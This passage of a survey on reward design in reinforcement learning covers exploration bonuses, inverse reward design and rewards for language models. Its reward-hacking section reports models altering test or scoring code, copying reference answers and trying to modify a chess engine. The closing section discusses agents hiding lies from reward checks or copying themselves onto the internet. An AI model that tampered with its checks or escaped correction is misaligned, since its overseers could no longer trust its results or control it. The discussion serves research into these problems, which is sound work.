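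An agent that already knows the probabilities of the television's pictures gets no bonus for watching, because the formula measures uncertainty about those probabilities, not randomness in the pictures. If the agent were unsure of the probabilities, it would get a bonus that shrank as it watched.

The theoretical guarantee relies on optimism. If the bonus is large enough, it covers the likely error in the average model, so with high probability the agent doesn't underestimate what it could achieve. If it then follows a poor policy, it must be overestimating that policy, and following it corrects the estimate. The agent therefore acts almost optimally in its actual world on all but a limited number of steps, which depends on how quickly its beliefs settle. If it knows that its world is deterministic, it needs to try each action only once in each state.

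With less prior knowledge, the guarantee has little bearing on practice. In a world with five states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.95, and error and risk parameters of 0.1 each, the published formulas require almost 5 × 10¹⁵ tries of each action in each state if beliefs about each action are independent. This figure is calculated from the theorem and does not appear in the paper. The proof also covers a slightly different agent, which makes a new plan only after it has tried an action often enough.

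The same calculation also helps explain count bonuses. When beliefs about each action are independent, the square-root term is at most 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the action has been tried. Sorg concludes that an existing bonus of β/√n can be seen as compensation for the same planning shortcut. Counting visits therefore makes sense for an agent that can't apply what it learns in one place to any other.

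Kolter and Ng had proposed a bonus that falls faster, as 1/(n + 1). The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that their guarantee takes effect sooner, but it compares the agent with the best Bayesian policy, which also has to learn about the world, instead of the best policy for the true world.

### The chain and the Wumpus

Sorg and his co-authors compared the bonuses in two worlds. The first is a chain of five states. One action moves the agent forward and gives a reward only at the far end, while the other returns it to the start and gives a fifth of that reward. With probability 0.2, the action the agent chooses has the effect of the other one. In the version reported below, the agent's beliefs about different states and actions were independent.

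The second world, Hunt the Wumpus, is a four-by-four cave with a hidden monster. Each cell has a pit with probability 0.2. The agent smells the monster from neighboring cells and feels a breeze next to a pit. It has one arrow. It gets a reward of 1 for killing the monster and -0.01 for every other step, and the episode ends if it misses its shot, falls into a pit or runs into the monster. The agent has only one life in each cave, so it can't learn from a fatal mistake.

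Every agent in the comparison knew the true probabilities of different caves and updated its beliefs correctly. The researchers searched for the best weight for each bonus. They also tested BOSS, which samples several possible worlds and plans as if it could choose which of those worlds it is in at each state.

| Method | Chain: total reward in 1,000 steps | Wumpus: reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
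| Average model, no bonus | 3,078 | 0.266 |
| Bonus of β/n | 3,430 | 0.293 |
| Bonus of β/√n | 3,462 | 0.291 |
| Variance-based bonus | 3,465 | 0.508 |
| BOSS | 3,003 | 0.183 |

The best possible policy scores 3,677 in the chain, and the standard errors are 20 to 50, so the three bonuses are indistinguishable there, as the theory predicts for independent beliefs. (The published description of the chain gives rewards of 1 and 0.2, but the totals imply rewards ten times as large.)

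In the cave, a breeze in one cell changes the probability of pits in several others. The variance-based bonus accounts for this and leads the agent to places where it will learn something. The count bonuses reward any action the agent has seldom taken, so with a large weight on the β/√n bonus, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions that taught it nothing, such as turning in circles. BOSS shot its arrow on the first step because it could choose a possible world where the monster was straight ahead.

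The variance-based agent wasn't optimal either. It sometimes kept locating pits after it had found the monster, because the bonus measures what the agent doesn't know, whether or not the agent needs to know it. This is a small case of the problem with the television's pixels.

### Curiosity from a sequence model

Information gain and the variance-based bonus both require explicit beliefs about possible worlds, which are hard to maintain in complex environments. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether information gain can be calculated from a sequence model's predictions alone. Their approach uses *in-context learning*, the ability of a trained model to adapt its predictions to the history in its input without changing its weights. After training on histories from many environments, such a model can approximate the predictions of a Bayesian learner.

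Some intrinsic rewards are functions of finitely many of the model's predicted probabilities, each for an observation given some part of the history. Researchers have proved that for any such reward, there is a distribution of environments in which the reward's expected value differs from the information gain, even if the model's predictions are perfect.

The proof uses a world with two states. On each step the state flips with probability θ, which is drawn at the start of each episode and then stays fixed. In one distribution, θ is always 0.25. In another, it is 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability. In both, the first transition has a 0.25 chance of being a flip, so a reward based only on predictions for that transition has the same expected value. But the agent learns nothing about θ from the transition in the first case, and 0.09 bits on average in the second.

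A reward that uses more steps can distinguish these two. However, the probability of any sequence of Q states depends only on the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^(Q−1). Different distributions can share all these averages, and so give identical predictions for Q steps, but have different information gains. In this construction, the possible difference shrinks as Q grows, because higher-degree polynomials can approximate the entropy curve more closely. The theorem therefore rules out an exact match at any finite horizon, but not a useful approximation.

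The closest practical candidate the researchers found compares the model's predictions for the rest of the episode with and without the current observation. If the observation improved those predictions, the agent may have learned something. But seeing where a ball is now helps predict where it will be next, even if the agent's model already includes all the laws of motion. The reward for this kind of information remains however long the episode lasts.

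The problem disappears in *Bayesian experimental design*, where each result depends on the agent's action and the hidden facts but not on the current state, as in the room with the television. In this setting, the reward based on later predictions approaches the information gain from below as episodes get longer. Because the sequence model can predict the result of repeating the same experiment, it can also calculate learning progress, which it can't do in general. On average, learning progress is never below the information gain. For one pixel of unknown probability, learning progress is 0.415 bits on the first look and the expected information gain is 0.279 bits.

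Elmoznino and colleagues tested these rewards on estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements, playing the code-breaking game Mastermind, and playing Alchemy, where the agent works out how potions change stones. Without noise, surprisal did as well as the other rewards in Mastermind and did well in Alchemy. With noise, it did worse than random choices in all three tasks. In the function task, the agent's score fell during training while its surprisal reward rose. The other two rewards still did well with noise, and in the function task they matched training directly on the evaluation measure. All three tasks belong to the restricted setting, so the experiments didn't measure how large the error would be outside it.

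### Adjusting the weight

A formula also needs a weight, and the best weight varies between tasks and over a lifetime. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to choose it for each state:

r = r_task + α β(s) r_int

The intrinsic reward, r_int, is a prediction error. The network learns to make β(s) r_int correlate with the task reward that follows, so curiosity is rewarded more in states that tend to lead to success. β(s) is limited to between 0.1 and 2, and α is set to 0.001.

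They compared this method with five fixed weights and with no intrinsic reward, using five random seeds on each of five small grid tasks. On the four tasks that involved keys, doors or objects, agents with adaptive weights learned faster early on, and their results varied less between seeds. In two of these four tasks, the weights fell towards their minimum as the agents improved.

The method had no clear advantage on the fifth task, finding a goal in a large empty room. Most attempts earned no task reward, so the intrinsic reward had nothing to correlate with, and the weights stayed close to their starting value. The method therefore helps least before the first success, when the agent most needs guidance about where to explore.

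The comparison has another weakness. The formula for the fixed-weight agents doesn't include α. If they really trained without it, their smallest weight was 0.1, while the adaptive weight never exceeded 0.002. Some of the improvement could then come from using a much smaller curiosity weight rather than from adapting it.

*SuS* (2026) describes a reward with two intrinsic terms, one for keeping to a coherent strategy and one for reaching strategically new situations. The agent learns their weights during training. The first term is supposed to matter more early on and the second later, which is another reason to doubt that fixed weights suit an agent's whole lifetime.

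### Can one formula serve every family?

Any of these formulas could be a candidate in the optimal reward problem, where how well it works, and even whether a term should be positive or negative, can depend on the agent and the tasks. Prediction-error formulas reward an agent for going where its model is wrong, but the best rewards Sorg found for the Dark Room and Windy World strongly penalized persistent model error, which those agents couldn't correct. Sorg compares this penalty to anxiety.

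How fast a bonus should fade also varies. A visit-count bonus shrinks permanently, but the planner in the three corridors needed one that increased again.

General formulas are still a sensible choice when the designer has no simulator to search with. They also make sense when the designer doesn't yet know the agent's later tasks, because a better model of the world is useful for many purposes. And they can be hard to beat. On simulated robots, the program search by Alet and colleagues only matched them.

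A designer who can run a search can combine it with these formulas. Sorg suggests using the count and variance bonuses as features in a larger reward search, which then sets their weights. The guarantee for the optimal reward still holds if the search can set every intrinsic weight to zero. The theorems behind these bonuses also give weights, but Sorg found that the best weights in practice tend to be much smaller.

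## Rewards stated by people, and how they carry over to new environments

A curiosity formula can help an agent explore, but it doesn't specify what the agent's owner wants done. For most artificial agents, a person specifies this by writing a reward function, usually with a few particular environments in mind. The agent may later have to work in environments the person never considered.

In the optimal reward problem, the designer knows what counts as success and must choose a reward that leads a limited agent to achieve it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead consider an agent that plans well and a limited designer who may leave something out of the reward. They propose that the agent treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one, taking into account which environment the designer had in mind when writing it.

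### Reading a reward as evidence

In one example, Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and the target. Later the robot comes across lava. Alice never thought about lava, so whatever reward her function gives for driving over it is an accident.

The reward for a route ξ is w · φ(ξ), where φ counts features such as the cells of each terrain and w holds their weights. Alice's stated weights are w̃, her intended weights are w*, and M̃ is the environment she designed for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the stated reward a *proxy*. The central assumption is that Alice is more likely to state a reward if it leads to behavior she really wants in M̃:

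P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β 𝔼[ w* · φ(ξ) | ξ ∼ π(w̃, M̃) ] )

Here π(w̃, M̃) is the robot's behavior under the stated reward, and β measures how good Alice is at choosing rewards. If β is 0, she chooses at random. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's beliefs about what she intended:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) P(w*)

Suppose the design map offers two routes to the target, one over six dirt cells and one over two grass cells. Each dirt cell has a reward of −1, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to a reward of −2 or −5 for each grass cell. Suppose β is 1, and half of the rewards Alice could state lead the robot over dirt and half over grass. She states one that leads over dirt. If the true reward for grass is −5, the dirt route is better by 4, and she would state such a reward with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98. If it is −2, the dirt route is worse by 2, and the probability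 is only 0.12. The robot should now assign a probability of 0.89 to the true reward for grass being −5.

It has learned nothing about lava. Neither route contains any, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero whichever reward Alice states, and the robot's beliefs about it stay as they were. Say that a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. On a new map, the robot can reach the target, worth 10, over two dirt cells and one lava cell, or take a detour over six dirt cells:

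| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −2 | 8 | 18 | 8 | −2 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally, with a weight of 0 on lava, drives through it. A robot that accounts for its uncertainty but maximises the average reward does the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their agent plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible weights. However, this agent also avoids new terrain that would be beneficial. If the terrain were gold worth 10, the robot would still take the detour and earn 14 less reward than by driving through.

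In simulations with lava on 5 per cent of the test map, agents that used this method entered lava much less often than agents that took the stated reward literally. This held even when the agents had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements per cell. All the methods did worse when the stated reward relied on a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

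The researchers generated the stated rewards in the simulations themselves, at random in the simpler tests, so the results don't show whether real designers make the kinds of mistake that the formula assumes. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, since normalising the likelihood requires a plan for every reward that Alice might have stated. One shortcut is to plan with the stated reward in the design environment and treat the resulting behavior as β demonstrations by Alice.

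The robot's set of possible true rewards must also include what Alice intended but didn't express. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that this set can differ from the set of rewards a designer can choose from. If no reward in the robot's set penalised lava, caution would not help the robot avoid it.

### One reward for each environment

A designer who tries to cover several environments with one function often fixes the behavior in one and breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and leave it to the computer to combine them. With θ for the true weights and θ̃ᵢ for those stated in environment Mᵢ, the combined belief is

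P(θ | θ̃₁, …, θ̃_N) ∝ P(θ) · Πᵢ P(θ̃ᵢ | θ, Mᵢ)

Each factor has the same form as in inverse reward design. A map with dirt and grass provides evidence about grass, and one with dirt and lava provides evidence about lava, so Alice never has to balance all three at once. This method makes rewards easier to write, but it doesn't make the robot cautious, because in a new environment the robot plans with the average of the weights it considers plausible.

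People recruited online tested the method by adjusting reward weights with sliders. Thirty worked on five grid maps, and 60 worked on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. The studies measured regret, the true reward lost by planning with the designed reward, in environments not used in the design. The grid study used 100 new maps.

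Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret. People also rated it much easier, with a mean score of 5.49 against 2.35 on the grid maps. Part of the improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference alone, so the researchers applied the same inference to the single rewards. Separate design still led to significantly lower regret.

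In follow-up experiments on a wider range of problems, the method had a smaller advantage, reducing time by 25.7 per cent and regret by 43.6 per cent. It helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. The two methods did about equally well with two terrains per map, because the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, because each map was then as hard as the whole problem. The saving in time was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

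Participants could see the route they were supposed to produce. This let the researchers measure regret exactly, but designers normally have to work out what good behavior looks like. The method also assumes that all the stated rewards reflect one true reward. If the designer's aims in two environments conflict, so that no single reward expresses both, the formula will still return a compromise.

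### Rewards that suit one learner

A reward can also fail to carry over to a different learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to set up an agent for the Hungry-Thirsty task. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain fitness-based reward, but 97 per cent of participants added to it. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average.

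The researchers then ran three standard algorithms with every reward that the participants had tried. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with at least one algorithm, an earlier reward beat the final choice by a margin of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 lives, or four per life. Of the 22 participants whose results they could assess this way, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted. One had tried a reward with which DDQN achieved about 28 fed steps per life, then submitted one with which it achieved 0.2.

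This measure is indirect because the researchers didn't use the participants' own algorithms and settings. The figure shows that many final choices carried over badly, but not that they had worked better with the original learner. Comparing several rewards under three algorithms also makes a large difference more likely to arise by chance.

A reward that works well with one algorithm can work much worse with another. In a direct comparison, one participant's reward led to 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C, or 46 steps per life against almost none. The researchers had picked this reward because the difference was so large. When they ran it 30 more times, the difference shrank to about 28 steps per life against 3, which is still a loss of about nine-tenths of the agent's fitness.

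### When to fit the reward to the agent

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted to one learning set-up if some other reward does worse there but better on average over a wider range of set-ups. Singh and colleagues fit the reward to the agent on purpose, so what they call an optimal reward may be overfitted by this definition.

The disagreement is mostly about what that range should contain. If a company will run only one planner, with a known memory and lifetime, the range contains only that planner, and a reward that makes up for its weaknesses is a good design. The forgetful planner in the three corridors needed a large bonus for neglected moves, and it doesn't matter that another agent would have done better without it.

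The warning applies when the agent will change, for example if a company replaces its learning algorithm or other people copy the reward function into their own projects. It also applies to research that compares algorithms, since a reward tuned for one algorithm gives it an unfair advantage. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as a statement of the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. A designer can then replace the second definition when the agent changes and keep the first. This is close to Singh's distinction between fitness and reward.

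The distinction matters for inverse reward design too. The corridor reward gives a large bonus for neglected moves. If a robot assumed the designer had written it for a perfect planner, it might conclude that the designer cared more about variety than about food. The likelihood formula avoids this mistake only if π describes the agent the designer was working with.

### One rule for thousands of tasks

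Developers of language models use reinforcement learning to train one model on a very large family of tasks, including mathematics, programming and medical questions. Nobody can write a separate reward function for every question, so developers use three kinds of general rule.

With a *checkable answer*, the reward is 1 if a program confirms the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The program may compare a number with an answer key, run code against tests, or check a formal proof. Only the key or tests change between tasks, so the rule carries over to any new task that has them. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after learning from constant interaction with a formal proving system.

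Many tasks have no single right answer. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, and another language model judges whether an answer meets each one. With cₖ equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, a simple reward is

r = Σₖ wₖ cₖ / Σₖ wₖ

For a medical question, the criteria might be that the answer tells the patient to see a doctor today (weight 5), states the maximum dose (weight 3) and avoids jargon (weight 2). An answer that leaves out only the dose scores 0.7. The criteria can be specific to one question or as broad as a company's published principles. A reader's comment on Steven Byrnes's essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* describes the broad kind, in which one language model interprets a specification or "constitution" to produce the reward for another.

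A *general reward model* needs no list. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes how people rank a language model's outputs from best to worst and developers train a second model on the rankings, which can then score answers to questions that nobody has ranked. The usual training rule sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so a difference of 2 in reward means that people should prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. Developers have also replaced the human rankings with a model's. Mathewson's examples include a reward model from 2022 that learned from YouTube videos and their transcripts. It measures how well 16 frames of video match a goal written in words, so a designer can state a new goal without writing new code.

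These rules differ in what they require for each new task. Checking an answer requires an answer key, and grading with a rubric requires criteria. A general reward model requires neither, but its score for an unfamiliar kind of answer is an extrapolation, much like the reward Alice's classifier gives lava.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for collecting dust might dump the dust out and collect it again.

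In small worlds, researchers can measure how often rewards lead to this. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each of the 30 submitted rewards and checked whether an agent following it would eat as often as one following the best policy for the task itself. Five rewards failed this test when food and water were in neighboring corners, and 16 (53 per cent) failed when they were in opposite corners. The longer walk meant that a good planner would exploit many rewards that had been safe before.

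One participant assigned a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, because the 0.3 rewards add up, even though the ranking of states looks reasonable. Most participants (83 per cent) chose values by judging how good each state was, and only about 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate over time.

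Some opportunity for hacking almost always exists. In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues showed mathematically that if two reward functions are not equivalent and neither is constant, some change in behavior increases the return of one and reduces the return of the other. This is because returns are linear in a policy's visit counts, so the two returns rise in different directions. The result holds when the agent can choose any policy, including random ones. It doesn't show that a learner will find the harmful change, but a more capable learner may. Experiments have found capability thresholds at which agents switch to a new strategy and the true reward drops sharply.

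With language models, the checker is often the weak point. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models had altered test or scoring code and copied reference answers they found among the task files. That year, Palisade Research told reasoning models to beat a stronger opponent at chess, and some tried to delete or modify the opponent's engine.

Training can make a rare reward hack common. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly in 10 per cent of its attempts and tampers with the tests in 1 per cent, and both earn a reward of 1. If training increases all rewarded behavior in the same proportion until nothing else is left, the model will tamper in one attempt out of 11. On a task it can't solve honestly, it will tamper every time. Adding harder tasks to the training set can therefore increase reward hacking even if the reward rule stays the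 same.

### Where future rewards should come from

Mathewson separates two problems that researchers tend to treat as one. The "RL Problem" is how to maximise a given reward, and the "Reward Problem" is how to get a reward that represents what people want. He thinks the second has received far too little attention because researchers mostly work in environments that, unlike the real world, are programmed, so someone can program the reward as well.

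His examples suggest that well-known successes took a lot of human work. Developers of a system for the video game Dota 2 based its reward on many signals from the game, weighted partly by their own judgment. When they rewarded only winning and losing, training was about ten times slower. In a racing game, an agent rewarded for progress around the track learned to follow a fast opponent and avoid the risk of a crash, so the designers added a reward for overtaking.

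Mathewson expects rewards to keep coming from people, through better methods of asking them what they want. He considers evolution a possible but slow alternative, and it leaves open where the fitness function would come from. He answers the objection that an algorithm should work with any reward by saying that nobody can know this without testing the algorithm on rewards that lead to interesting behavior.

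In their 2025 paper on what they call the "Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that rewards should come from an agent's experience of its environment and not from human prejudgement. A person who rates a fitness plan by reading it is prejudging it, whereas a change in the user's resting heart rate after a month on the plan is a grounded signal. User feedback would still adjust which signals count. For example, if the plan improved a user's heart rate but left them exhausted, their complaints could increase the weight on sleep.

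This resembles the two loops of the optimal reward problem, with the user's satisfaction as fitness and the reward built from the grounded signals. It is closer to Mathewson's position than it first appears, since people still provide the final measure. The main practical difference is that the agent can learn from consequences that no human rater would have foreseen.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he denies that they know how to make such agents follow instructions or care about people. His central objection, which he repeats in a discussion of *Reward Function Design: a starter pack*, is that if users can adjust 100 reward parameters but every setting leads to dangerous behavior, a clever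 method of adjusting them doesn't help. He calls such a set of rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". In the optimal reward problem, r⋆ is defined as the best member of R, which doesn't guarantee that it is good enough.

Byrnes gives two reasons to expect bad behavior from the usual kinds of reward. First, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function can respond only to lies it detects. Second, an agent chooses plans by its learned values, which match the reward in familiar situations but may depart from it in new ones. This problem is called *goal misgeneralization*, and a better reward function alone would not solve it. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug even though they would find it highly rewarding. If an agent might copy itself onto the internet or rewrite its own reward function, correcting it afterward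 could be too late.

The first argument is strong for rewards based only on outward behavior, which Byrnes calls "behaviorist". It is weaker when the critic reads the state directly, as in the grid worlds, because an agent there can't hide its hunger. Byrnes's claim that all the rewards Silver and Sutton have in mind are dangerous is harder to establish. He supports it by argument, and nobody can yet test it on the agents he is worried about.

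He also expects specification gaming (reward hacking) to become a serious problem again, because reward functions are written in code and not in natural language (*Foom & Doom 2*). Rubrics partly address this, since a language model that reads plain instructions may recognise tampering that a simple test would miss. But the model can judge only what it is shown, so lies it can't detect still go unpenalised.

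In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes proposes making reward design its own research field. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and that neuroscientists who work on AI similarly neglect the brain's innate rewards. He thinks those innate rewards are the best place to look, because they lead at least some people to feel compassion and follow norms. He hypothesizes that human social drives respond partly to what a person is thinking, not just to what the person does. Curiosity rewards already work similarly, since they depend on the agent's own predictions.

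He doesn't claim to have a finished design. He accepts that even a good kind of reward function would have settings that could only be chosen by experiment, and that the results might not carry over from the test environment to the real world. For example, an AI might pass every test by showing compassion for the other AIs it was trained with, but be indifferent to humans.
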